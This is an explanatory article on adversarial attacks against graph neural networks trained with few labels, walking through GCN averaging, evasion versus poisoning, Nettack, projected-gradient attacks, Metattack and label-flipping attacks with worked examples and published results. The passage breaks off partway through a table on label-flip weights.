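# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks trained with few labels

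## Graphs, scarce labels and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that forms a network, such as papers that cite one another, accounts linked as friends or proteins that interact. Its most common task is node classification, in which the model uses a network and the known classes of some of its nodes to predict the classes of the rest. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) showed that a few deliberate changes to the links or the node data can make such models fail, and many papers on attacks and defences followed. In most of the networks these papers use, only a small share of the nodes have known classes. A model trained on so few examples may be easier to manipulate, because each example counts for more, but this needs careful testing.

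### Three papers and two citations

A small citation graph might contain three papers, with one citation joining paper 1 to paper 2 and another joining paper 2 to paper 3. The papers are the nodes and the citations are the edges, treated here as undirected. Each node has a feature vector, which here counts the words "neuron" and "chromosome" in the paper's text: (2, 0) for paper 1, (1, 1) for paper 2 and (0, 1) for paper 3. Paper 1 is labeled "neural networks" and paper 3 is labeled "genetic algorithms". Paper 2 has no label, and its word counts don't indicate which one fits, because each word appears once.

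The adjacency matrix records the edges, with a 1 wherever two nodes share one:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The standard simple GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN), from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of it computes

$$H^{\text{new}}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H\,W\right)$$

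Here $H$ holds one row of numbers per node (the features, in the first layer). $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own features. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $d_i$ is the number of links of node $i$, including the self-link. $W$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each node takes a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours', and the weight between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. These weights depend only on the graph, so training does not change them.

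With self-links, the three papers have 2, 3 and 2 links. In the sum for paper 2, its own features therefore have a weight of 1/3 and each neighbour's have a weight of $1/\sqrt6$, about 0.41. Its "neuron" entry becomes 0.41 × 2 + 0.33 × 1 + 0.41 × 0 = 1.15, and its "chromosome" entry 0.41 × 0 + 0.33 × 1 + 0.41 × 1 = 0.74. To keep the example short, let $W$ leave these sums unchanged, so that they are the scores for the two classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, with 60% for "neural networks".

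| | Word counts | After one layer | After one layer, citation 1–2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 0.41) | (2.00, 0.00) |
| Paper 2 | (1, 1) | (1.15, 0.74) | (0.50, 1.00) |
| Paper 3 | (0, 1) | (0.41, 0.91) | (0.50, 1.00) |

Deleting one citation lowers the probability to 38% and flips the prediction, even though the text of paper 2 and all the labels are unchanged. GCNs used in practice usually have two layers, so an edge affects nodes two steps away.

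Averaging over neighbours helps because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN scored 0.798, while a two-layer network that ignored the edges scored 0.559. Not every graph is homophilic. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-GPS++*, give the example of transaction networks, where fraudsters link to honest users rather than to each other. A plain GCN learns poor representations on such graphs. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that drawing on many nodes might make a prediction more robust than relying on a single node, but might also let one manipulated node mislead the predictions for many others.

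### One graph for training and testing

Training picks the weights that minimise a loss over the labelled nodes $V_L$ only:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{v\in V_L}\ln Z_{v,c_v}$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $Z_{v,c_v}$ is the probability that the model gives to node $v$'s true class. In the toy graph the sum has two terms, for papers 1 and 3. Paper 1's row after one layer is (1.41, 0.41), and the 0.41 under "chromosome" comes entirely from paper 2. Paper 2 therefore affects training through the citation between them, even though it has no label.

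Researchers call this setting transductive because the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing. In an inductive setting, new nodes arrive after training. Most of the standard benchmarks are transductive, which blurs the distinction between evasion and poisoning attacks that is clear elsewhere in machine learning. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input of a trained model, while in a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before the model trains on it. Zügner and colleagues noted that in a transductive setting, changing a test node's edges is also a poisoning attack, since the model has to learn from the same graph. For example, the deletion above also changed paper 1, a training example, from (1.41, 0.41) to (2, 0).

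Researchers can still study evasion on these benchmarks by training on the clean graph, freezing the weights and then changing edges. However, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that because the defender has already had the clean graph, a model could store it and substitute it for any later graph. They proved that such a model is perfectly robust and loses no clean accuracy, though it has learned nothing about resisting attacks. High robustness to evasion on a transductive benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would be robust on new nodes.

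### Few labels for old classes, or new classes altogether

"Few labels" covers two different situations. In one, all the classes are known in advance and each has a handful of labelled nodes. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labels per class, and many later papers have used their split. They also defined the label rate as the number of labelled training nodes divided by the total number of nodes.

| Graph | Nodes | Classes | Training labels | Label rate | Split used by |
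|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 140 | 5.2% | Kipf and Welling |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 6 | 120 | 3.6% | Kipf and Welling |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 3 | 60 | 0.3% | Kipf and Welling |

Datasets with the same number of labels per class can have very different label rates. Cora and Pubmed both have 20 labelled examples per class, but Pubmed's label rate is one-seventeenth of Cora's. Labels can also be much scarcer. On NELL, a knowledge graph with 210 classes, Kipf and Welling gave the model one labelled example per class. However, they tuned the training settings on another 500 labelled nodes, more than three times the 140 used to train the Cora model, so labels can be less scarce than they appear.

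Cora-ML, which appears in many attack papers, is a different graph from Cora. It has 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges and 7 classes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) labelled 10% of the nodes, or 281. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 40% of the nodes for training in one example, or about 1,124, and described labels as sparse compared with image data. A result "with sparse labels" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many nodes were labelled.

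The other situation is the arrival of new classes with few known members, such as a new interest group in a social network or a newly discovered protein function. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Node Classification on Graphs with Few-Shot Novel Labels* that an ordinary semi-supervised GNN has a fixed list of classes, so its owner would have to retrain a classifier from scratch for each new class. A meta-learner avoids this by training over many small tasks made from well-labelled classes, so that it can adapt to a new task from few examples. A prompted pre-trained model also aims to do this, but it first learns from the graph without the new labels, and then a small learned addition to its input, the prompt, fits it to the new task.

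The usual task is N-way K-shot classification, in which the model uses K labelled examples of each of N classes to classify other nodes. The labelled examples form the support set, and the nodes to classify form the query set. For example, suppose two new subjects, quantum learning and protein design, appear in a citation graph. In a 2-way 1-shot task, the support set contains one labelled paper on each subject, P on quantum learning and Q on protein design. The query set is every other paper on either subject. If the GNN represents P as (1, 0), Q as (0, 1) and a query paper R as (0.7, 0.4), then R lies 0.50 from P and 0.92 from Q, so a learner that classifies by distance assigns R to quantum learning. Lan and colleagues use a distance rule of this kind. Other meta-learners take a few training steps on the support set instead.

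With one shot, P is the only labelled example of quantum learning, so an attacker who swaps the labels of P and Q reverses the answer for every query paper. The system as a whole is not short of labels, though. Liu and colleagues assume sufficient labelled nodes for the classes of the training tasks, and Lan and colleagues assume that every node's status is known for the old classes. An attacker could therefore poison either the large set of labels used to train the meta-learner or the tiny set it is given for a new task. The suspicion about scarcity concerns the tiny set.

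### The attacker's options

Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, cover most attacks with one formula. For a single graph $G$ it comes to

$$\max_{\hat G}\ \sum_{i}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)_i,\,y_i\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{j\in V_L}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(G')_j,\,y_j\big)$$

The attacker looks for the changed graph $\hat G$ that gives the largest loss on the nodes $i$ under attack, while the defender trains on a graph $G'$. The attack is evasion if $G'$ is the clean graph and poisoning if $G'=\hat G$. Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate change to the graph also changes the trained weights.

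Attacks also differ in what the attacker may change. Structural perturbations insert or delete edges, for example by creating fake friendships. Feature attacks alter the node data. Label attacks flip the known classes of training nodes, and they only make sense as poisoning, since a trained model no longer uses the labels. (A meta-learner is a partial exception, because it uses new labels each time it adapts.) A budget limits the changes, either to a fixed number or to a share of the total. Gosch and colleagues use separate budgets for label flips and edge changes, where inserting or deleting an edge counts as 1 and moving an edge counts as 2. Many attacks must also be hard to notice. Zügner and Günnemann allow only slight shifts in how many edges nodes have, and they forbid any change that leaves a node with none, which rules out the deletion in the three-paper example.

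Some attackers want one particular node misclassified, such as a fraudster's own account, while others want to lower accuracy across the whole graph. For a single target, Zügner and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which change the target node itself, from influencer attacks, which change only other nodes. Influencer attacks are possible because GNNs average over neighbours. A classifier that treats each photograph separately can't be attacked this way at test time.

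Attackers also differ in what they know. Sun and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything, including the trained weights, grey-box when the attacker has partial information, and black-box when the attacker can only submit queries and read the answers. Zügner and Günnemann's attacker has partial information. It knows the whole graph and the training labels but not the victim's model, so it plans the attack on a substitute model. They also tested an attacker that could see only 30% of the nodes. By changing 10% of the edges, it still raised a GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%.

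The effect of label scarcity depends partly on what the attacker knows. An attacker without the test nodes' labels can train a model on the known labels and use its predictions for the rest. If the defender has fewer labels, this attacker does too. Its predictions should then be less accurate, which might partly offset the harm to the defender.

### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly when nobody has interfered. Attacked accuracy is the same share under attack. For evasion it belongs to the same trained model, and for poisoning to a new model trained on the altered data. The drop is the difference:

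$$\text{drop}=\text{clean accuracy}-\text{attacked accuracy}$$

In their 2019 experiments on Cora-ML, Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the edges, about 399, before training, which lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 75.5%. These figures are averages over five choices of which nodes carry labels and ten training runs for each attack. Gosch and colleagues argued in 2023 that limiting only the total number of changes gives the attacker too much freedom, because the average Cora-ML node has fewer than six neighbours and an attacker with hundreds of changes can replace whole neighbourhoods. They therefore added a limit on the changes to each node.

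When labels are scarce, the scale used to measure an attack's damage can determine which model appears more robust. Suppose an attack lowers the accuracy of a model trained with many labels from 80% to 70%, and that of a model trained with few labels from 60% to 51%. The model with many labels loses more in percentage points (10 against 9) but less as a share of its clean accuracy (12.5% against 15%). Its errors increase by 50%, compared with 22.5% for the model with few labels. A model with few labels usually starts with lower accuracy and has less to lose, so a small drop in points can hide a serious failure. Low accuracy under attack, however, may only mean that the model was already poor before the attack.

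The main measure here is the drop in accuracy in points, shown with clean accuracy wherever a study gives both. A fair comparison between different numbers of labels keeps the attacker's type of change, timing, aim, knowledge and budget the same. The question is whether the drop then grows as labelled examples become fewer.

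## How changed edges mislead a graph model

Suppose that a node of class A has three neighbours, all of class A. Every node of class A has the features (1, 0), and every node of class B has (0, 1). A model that takes the plain average of the node's own features and its neighbours' gets (1, 0), which clearly indicates class A. An attacker then links the node to two nodes of class B. The average now covers six nodes instead of four:

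$$\frac{4\,(1,0)+2\,(0,1)}{6}=\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13\right)$$

The averaged feature has moved one third of the way towards class B, although the node's own features and all the labels are unchanged. Two edges are not enough to change the prediction. With five such edges, the average contains five B nodes and four A nodes, and a model that picks the class with the larger entry predicts B. A GCN weights neighbours by their number of links and usually has two layers, so its exact figures would differ.

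The hard part for the attacker is choosing which edges to change. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and therefore 3,946,645 pairs of nodes. The attacker can flip any pair by inserting a missing edge or deleting an existing one, so there are about 7.8 trillion ways to choose just two flips. Attacks on images avoid such a search by following the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change to each pixel. An edge can't change by a small amount because it is either present or absent. Three methods from 2018 and 2019 get around this problem, and later attacks build on them.

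### Nettack

Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, attacks one node at a time. For a target $v_0$ whose class is $c_{\text{old}}$, the attacker wants

$$\max_{\hat G}\ \Big[\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\ln Z_{v_0,c}-\ln Z_{v_0,c_{\text{old}}}\Big]$$

where $Z$ holds the class probabilities of a model trained on the changed graph $\hat G$. The bracket compares the strongest wrong class with the right one, and the model misclassifies the target once it is positive.

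Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate graph, so the attacker instead trains a substitute once, on the clean graph, and keeps its weights fixed during the search. The substitute is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers, so it reduces to $\text{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, $X$ the features and $W$ a single weight matrix. The softmax cancels out of the difference above, which leaves only the target's row of $\hat A^2XW$. Flipping an edge leaves $XW$ unchanged and alters only a few entries of $\hat A^2$. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time, so the attacker can calculate the exact effect of each flip on the substitute.

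The attacker uses a greedy search, which lists the edge flips that the constraints allow, calculates the target's score after each one, makes the best flip and repeats from the changed graph until the budget runs out. The same search can also change node features, in which case each step makes whichever change scores higher, edge or feature. The attacker needs the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the victim's weights or architecture. Even an attacker who saw only 10% of the graph did significant harm with a direct attack.

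In the 2018 experiments, the substitute trained on labels for 10% of the nodes and used another 10% to decide when to stop. Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets in each of five random splits, all of which the substitute had classified correctly. The budget for each target was its number of neighbours plus two, counting changes to both edges and features. They then trained a GCN on the changed graph and recorded the share of targets that it still classified correctly:

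| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Simple gradient attack | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack through five of the target's neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Nettack on the target itself | 1% | 2% | 6% |

PolBlogs is a network of political blogs with two classes and no node features. The attack budget was large. In the averaging example, a node with $d$ neighbours of its own class has $d+1$ nodes in its average, so $d+2$ insertions are exactly enough to put another class in the majority. The table therefore mostly shows the effect of an attacker who can outnumber a whole neighbourhood. However, the substitute misclassified a target after about three changes on average.

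The simple gradient attack did worse than Nettack because the gradient often gave a poor estimate of the effect of adding or removing a whole edge, and sometimes had the wrong sign. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) illustrated the problem using ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Its value rises from 0 to 1 when its input does, but its gradient at 0 is 0, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the increase. They instead added up the gradients at several points between "edge absent" and "edge present", a technique called integrated gradients. This lets the attacker score many candidate flips in parallel instead of testing each one.

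### The projected-gradient attack

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, calculated a gradient for every pair of nodes, linked or not, and flipped the pairs with the largest values. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, went further and allowed partial flips during the search. They write the changed graph as

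$$A'=A+(\bar A-A)\circ S$$

where $\bar A$ has a 1 for every missing edge and $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. If $S_{ij}$ is 1, the edge between $i$ and $j$ flips, and if it is 0, nothing changes. The attacker first lets each entry take any value from 0 to 1. With the entries collected in a vector $s$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{s}\ f(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k s_k\le\varepsilon,\quad 0\le s_k\le1$$

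where $\varepsilon$ is the budget in edges and $f$ is low when the model makes many errors. One version of $f$ is the training loss with its sign reversed. Another is the margin by which the right class beats its strongest rival. This version stops falling once a node is wrong by a set amount, so the attacker gains nothing by spending more edges on it.

In each round, the attacker moves $s$ a little in the direction that lowers $f$, then projects it onto the nearest vector that satisfies the constraints. For example, suppose the budget is one edge and a gradient step gives three candidates the values 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Capping each value at 1 leaves a total of 1.7, which exceeds the budget. The projection instead subtracts 0.4 from each of the original values and sets any negative result to zero, giving 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 1.

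After 200 rounds, the attacker treats the values as probabilities and draws actual edges from them. In the example, a draw has an 80% chance of including the first edge and a 20% chance of including the second. A draw with both exceeds the budget, so the attacker discards it. Xu and colleagues made 20 draws and kept the most harmful one within the budget.

This attacker needs more knowledge than Nettack's, because the gradient depends on the weights of the trained model. It does not need the true labels of the test nodes, since predictions from a separately trained model can stand in for them. In its basic form this is an evasion attack. Xu and colleagues tested it in 2019 on GCNs trained with 140 labelled nodes on Cora and 120 on Citeseer, with a budget of 5% of the edges:

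| Attack on fixed weights | Cora error | Citeseer error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy gradient attack, one edge at a time | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Projected gradient, reversed loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Projected gradient, margin | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE is a baseline that deletes random edges within classes and inserts random edges between classes. The projected-gradient attack did more harm than the greedy one, perhaps because it can revise an early choice as the other edges change. Larger budgets raised the error on Cora to 32.7% when up to 10% of the edges could be changed and to 40.2% when up to 20% could.

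### Metattack

The attacks above choose edges for a model with fixed weights. However, a victim that trains on the changed graph learns different weights, and these may undo some of the damage or add to it. Zügner and Günnemann built Metattack to plan for this. The attacker solves the poisoning form of the general attack problem, which has two levels:

$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat G)\big)$$

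$\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs that the budget and the other constraints allow. The inner level is the victim's training, and the outer level is the attacker's choice of edges.

Training is a series of small steps, and each step depends on the graph. With a step size of $\alpha$,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the graph as well as on the current weights.

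The attacker can therefore differentiate through the whole series, as if the graph were a setting of the training procedure. After $T$ steps, the gradient is

$$\nabla_G\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial f}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial G}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_T}\nabla_G\theta_T\right]$$

The term $\partial f/\partial G$ is the direct effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights stay the same. The other term is the effect of the edge on the weights, which the attacker builds up step by step:

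$$\nabla_G\theta_{t+1}=\nabla_G\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_G\,g_t$$

An added edge can change the prediction for a test node through training even when it has no direct effect on that node, as a model with one weight shows. The model predicts $\theta$ times a node's averaged feature, and the right answer is always 1. An extra edge of strength $a$ lowers the averaged feature of the only training node from 1 to $1-a$ but leaves that of the only test node at 1. If training starts at $\theta=0$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.5 on half the squared error, the weight becomes $0.5(1-a)$, and so does the test prediction. An attacker who holds the weights fixed would ignore the edge, because its direct effect on the test node is zero. When training is taken into account, the gradient of the test prediction with respect to $a$ is −0.5, because the edge distorts the example from which the model learns.

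The full attack goes as follows:

1. Train a substitute model on the clean graph and predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start again from random weights and train the substitute on the current graph, for 100 steps in the main experiments.
3. Calculate the gradient through those steps for every pair of nodes, and reverse its sign for pairs that already share an edge, since the only possible change there is a deletion.
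4. Flip the pair with the highest score that the constraints allow.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With a budget of 5% of the edges on Cora-ML, the attacker trains the substitute 399 times. The attack requires the same knowledge as Nettack and also uses a linearised GCN as the substitute.

The attacker wants to raise the loss on the test nodes but doesn't have their labels, so Zügner and Günnemann tried two other losses to raise instead. The training-label version uses the loss on the labelled nodes. They reasoned that a model with high training error will probably do badly elsewhere too, although an overfitted model can do badly on new nodes even when its training error is low. The pseudo-label version uses the loss on the unlabelled nodes, with the predictions from step 1 in place of their true classes. In both versions, the substitute model trains only on the real labels.

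The 2019 experiments used labels for 10% of the nodes. The errors below are those of GCNs trained on the changed graphs:

| Graph (clean error) | Attack | 1% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (16.6%) | DICE | 16.6% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| | Metattack, training labels | 16.2% | 22.0% | 37.3% |
| | Metattack, pseudo-labels | 17.0% | 24.5% | 34.5% |
| Citeseer (28.5%) | DICE | 28.4% | 28.9% | 29.7% |
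| | Metattack, training labels | 28.3% | 30.3% | 31.8% |
| | Metattack, pseudo-labels | 29.2% | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| PolBlogs (6.4%) | DICE | 7.7% | 11.2% | 14.4% |
| | Metattack, training labels | 9.4% | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| | Metattack, pseudo-labels | 11.4% | 22.5% | 26.1% |

Changing 1% of the edges had almost no effect on accuracy on the two citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer. At 5% on Citeseer, the GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignores the edges. Accuracy fell at a smaller percentage on PolBlogs, but the same percentage allows more changes per node there. Five per cent of its edges is about 836, or 0.68 per node, compared with 0.14 on Cora-ML and 0.09 on Citeseer. PolBlogs nodes also have no features for a model to use.

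Wrong pseudo-labels hardly weaken Metattack when 10% of nodes are labeled, though they might at much lower label rates. When Zügner and Günnemann gave the attack the true test labels instead, a 5% budget produced errors of 21.0% on Cora-ML and 34.2% on Citeseer, slightly lower than with pseudo-labels.

Another of their tests separates the damage to the weights from the damage to the graph. They changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges, trained weights on the clean and poisoned graphs, and tested each set of weights on both graphs. Weights from the clean graph scored 85% on it and 83% on the poisoned one. Weights from the poisoned graph scored only 52% on the clean graph. Metattack therefore works almost entirely by corrupting the weights the model learns. The number of labels could matter here, since training depends on the labelled nodes, whereas the averaging example would give the same result with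 any number of labels.

Xu and colleagues found a matching pattern on Cora. Against fixed weights, Metattack raised the error to only 22.7%, while projected gradients raised it to 28.0%. They also built a version of their own attack that alternates between retraining the model and changing the edges. Against retrained models, this version raised the error to 30.8% and Metattack raised it to 29.6%. On Citeseer, Metattack was slightly ahead. They cautioned that the retrained weights might have been poor in any case.

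### Cheaper and more reliable gradients

Metattack takes a lot of time and memory because it retrains the substitute for every edge it changes and stores the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle about 20,000 nodes. The gradient also depends on how long the substitute trains. When they cut training from 100 steps to 10, the pseudo-label version of the attack became stronger on Cora-ML (29.7% error instead of 24.5%) but weaker on Citeseer (29.9% instead of 34.6%).

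*Everything Perturbed All at Once* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reduced the time and memory an attack needs by combining partial edges with a much shorter simulation of training. Its method, DGA, gives every pair of nodes a probability of sharing an edge. In each round, it draws a sparse graph from these probabilities, trains an already trained substitute model for one more step, and updates all the probabilities together. It samples the actual edge flips only at the end. On Cora, with changes limited to 5% of the edges, the faster version of DGA took 15 seconds and 1.6 GB of memory, while Metattack took 172 seconds and 22 GB.

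With 1% of the edges in Cora changed, the attack that needs less computation lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 79.9%, while Metattack with pseudo-labels lowered it only to 82.1%. With 5% changed, Metattack did more harm, lowering accuracy to 75.5%, compared with 78.1% for the other attack. Metattack's advantage was much larger on PolBlogs, where it lowered accuracy to 76.4%, compared with 87.0% for the other attack.

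These attacks may not carry over well to other models. In the same experiments, Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, on the poisoned graphs. With 5% of edges changed, Metattack lowered these networks' accuracy on Cora only from 84.1% to 83.6%, and DGA lowered it to 82.8%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim model's architecture may therefore achieve much less than the results for GCNs suggest.

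*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier attempts to make the gradient itself more reliable. AtkSE steadies the gradient by using altered copies of the graph and carrying over part of the previous gradient, and GraD directs the attack towards nodes that the model still classifies correctly. Such refinements don't always help in practice. When Liu, Wang and colleagues ran GraD on Cora, changing 5% of the edges, accuracy fell only to 82.3%, though GraD had originally been tested on whole graphs rather than on the largest connected part.

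Yoon and colleagues found a more basic fault in the substitute. It learns only from labelled nodes, which biases Metattack towards edges that touch them. Their own attack, Metacon, adds a contrastive loss, which compares node representations with one another and needs no labels, so the substitute can learn from every node. They report that Metacon does more harm than earlier attacks that use gradients through training. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack, an older method, among the attacks it scores.

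All of these attacks could also work against link prediction, in which a model estimates whether two nodes should share an edge. The attacker only has to replace the classification loss with one for links. Many link prediction models compare the two nodes' representations, for example by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. In the averaging example, the two insertions lower the target's score with a typical class A node from 1 to 2/3 and raise its score with a class B node from 0 to 1/3.

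### Why attackers mostly insert edges between classes

Zügner and Günnemann counted the changes that Metattack made to Cora-ML:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Deletions | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About four in five changes were insertions, mostly between classes. One reason is that insertions offer far more choice, since Cora-ML has about 490 missing edges for every existing one. Another is visible in the averaging example. Deleting one of the node's three original neighbours achieves nothing at first, because the remaining ones still average to (1, 0). A deletion only helps once the node has a neighbour of the wrong class, and even then an insertion usually helps more:

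| Class B neighbours so far | Share of class B | After one more insertion | After deleting a class A neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 43% | 50% | 50% |

In homophilic graphs, most nodes start near the top of this table. Deletions matter more for a node whose neighbours already disagree, such as paper 2 in the three-paper graph, where removing one citation was enough.

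Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in all the attacks they examined, including Nettack, and found that changing edges was more effective than changing features. They measured the similarity of two papers by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in either. For one target in Cora-ML with three neighbours, Nettack deleted the edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target. Some defences prune edges between dissimilar nodes for this reason.

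Connecting nodes of different classes is not enough to make an edge harmful, though. On Cora-ML, 88% of the edges Metattack inserted crossed classes, only slightly more than the 86% expected for random pairs if the seven classes were equal in size. DICE knows all the true labels and inserts edges only between classes, yet with changes amounting to 5% of the edges it raised the error on Cora-ML by only 1.4 points, while Metattack raised it by 7.9. Metattack showed a slight tendency to link nodes that were far apart and had few neighbours, but Zügner and Günnemann found no clear difference from ordinary edges and left open why its changes do so much damage.

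### Why nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack

If a node has $d$ neighbours of its own class and the attacker inserts $m$ neighbours of another, the other class makes up $m/(d+1+m)$ of the average. A fixed number of insertions therefore has less effect as $d$ grows:

| Neighbours of the node's own class | Share of the other class after two insertions | Insertions needed for a majority |
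|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 5 |
| 10 | 15% | 12 |
| 30 | 6% | 32 |
| 100 | 2% | 102 |

In a GCN, a neighbour's influence also depends on how many links it has. The weight between two nodes is $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, where $d$ is a node's number of links, including its self-link, so an inserted neighbour with 3 links counts three times as much as one with 27. This may be why Metattack slightly favours nodes with few neighbours.

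In 2018, Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack cut the share of targets classified correctly from 87.8% to 0.3% among nodes with one to five neighbours, and from 100% to 5% among those with more than 100. The attacker could make as many changes as the target had neighbours, plus two, which allowed more than 100 changes for the best-connected nodes and at most seven for the least connected. With the same number of changes for every target, the difference in accuracy between the two groups should be much larger.

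## How changed training labels mislead a graph model

Metattack corrupts the weights a model learns by changing the graph. An attacker who can change training labels can corrupt those weights without touching the graph. Labels often come from crowd workers, automated processes or scraped web pages, and false ones are hard to spot because people can't check a node's class by looking at it, as they could with a photograph. *Adversarial label-flipping attack and defense for graph neural networks*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2020), claims to be the first study of such attacks on GNNs.

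Label flipping has the same two levels as Metattack, with labels in place of edges:

$$\max_{H}\ \mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*},Y_U\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta,H\big),\qquad \|H-Y_L\|_0\le 2\varepsilon|V_L|$$

$Y_L$ has one row for each labelled node, with a 1 in the column for its class and zeros elsewhere. $H$ is the attacker's version of $Y_L$, and $Y_U$ holds the true classes of the test nodes. The budget $\varepsilon$ is now a share of the labels. The last expression counts the entries that differ, and it includes a 2 because each flipped label changes two entries, one from 1 to 0 and one from 0 to 1.

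With 140 labels and seven classes, an attacker can choose from 840 single label flips, compared with almost four million single edge changes on Cora-ML, one for each pair of nodes. But there are about 50 quadrillion ways to make seven flips, and measuring the exact effect of each requires training a new model.

### The most harmful single flip

An attacker who can flip only one label can try every possible flip. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) did this in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, using a part of Cora-ML with 93 nodes and three classes. They made ten splits, each with 19 nodes for training, 19 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop) and 55 for testing. The most harmful flip lowered a GCN's average accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36%, or about nine more errors among the 55 test nodes.

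This is a large effect for one label, but some of it may be due to chance. The search picked the flip that most reduced accuracy on the test nodes, where each node accounts for 1.8 points, and accuracy varied by about six points between splits. The experiment also didn't include the same graph with more labels, so it can't show how much of the damage came from having few labels.

### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

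For larger budgets, the attacker needs a substitute that doesn't have to be retrained for every candidate. Zhang and colleagues used the linearised GCN again, but trained it by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Their attack, LafAK, handled two classes. Lingam and colleagues extended the substitute to any number of classes. If $\hat X=\hat A^2X$ holds the averaged features, and $\hat X_L$ and $\hat X_U$ are its rows for the labelled and test nodes, the best weights have an exact formula:

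$$\theta^*=\big(\hat X_L^{\top}\hat X_L+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\hat X_L^{\top}H$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The scores for the test nodes are then

$$\hat Y_U=\hat X_U\theta^*=QH,\qquad Q=\hat X_U\big(\hat X_L^{\top}\hat X_L+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\hat X_L^{\top}$$

Each score is therefore a weighted sum of training labels, and $Q_{il}$ is the weight of label $l$ in the prediction for test node $i$. $Q$ does not depend on the labels, so the attacker calculates it once. Flipping label $l$ from class $a$ to class $b$ subtracts $Q_{il}$ from node $i$'s score for $a$ and adds it to the score for $b$.

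For example, suppose two labelled nodes of class A have averaged features (1, 0), one labelled node of class B has (0, 1), and $\lambda=1$. A test node with features $(x_1,x_2)$ then gives each A label a weight of $x_1/3$ and the B label a weight of $x_2/2$:

| Test node | True class | Weight of each A label | Weight of the B label | Scores (A, B) | Scores after one A label becomes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
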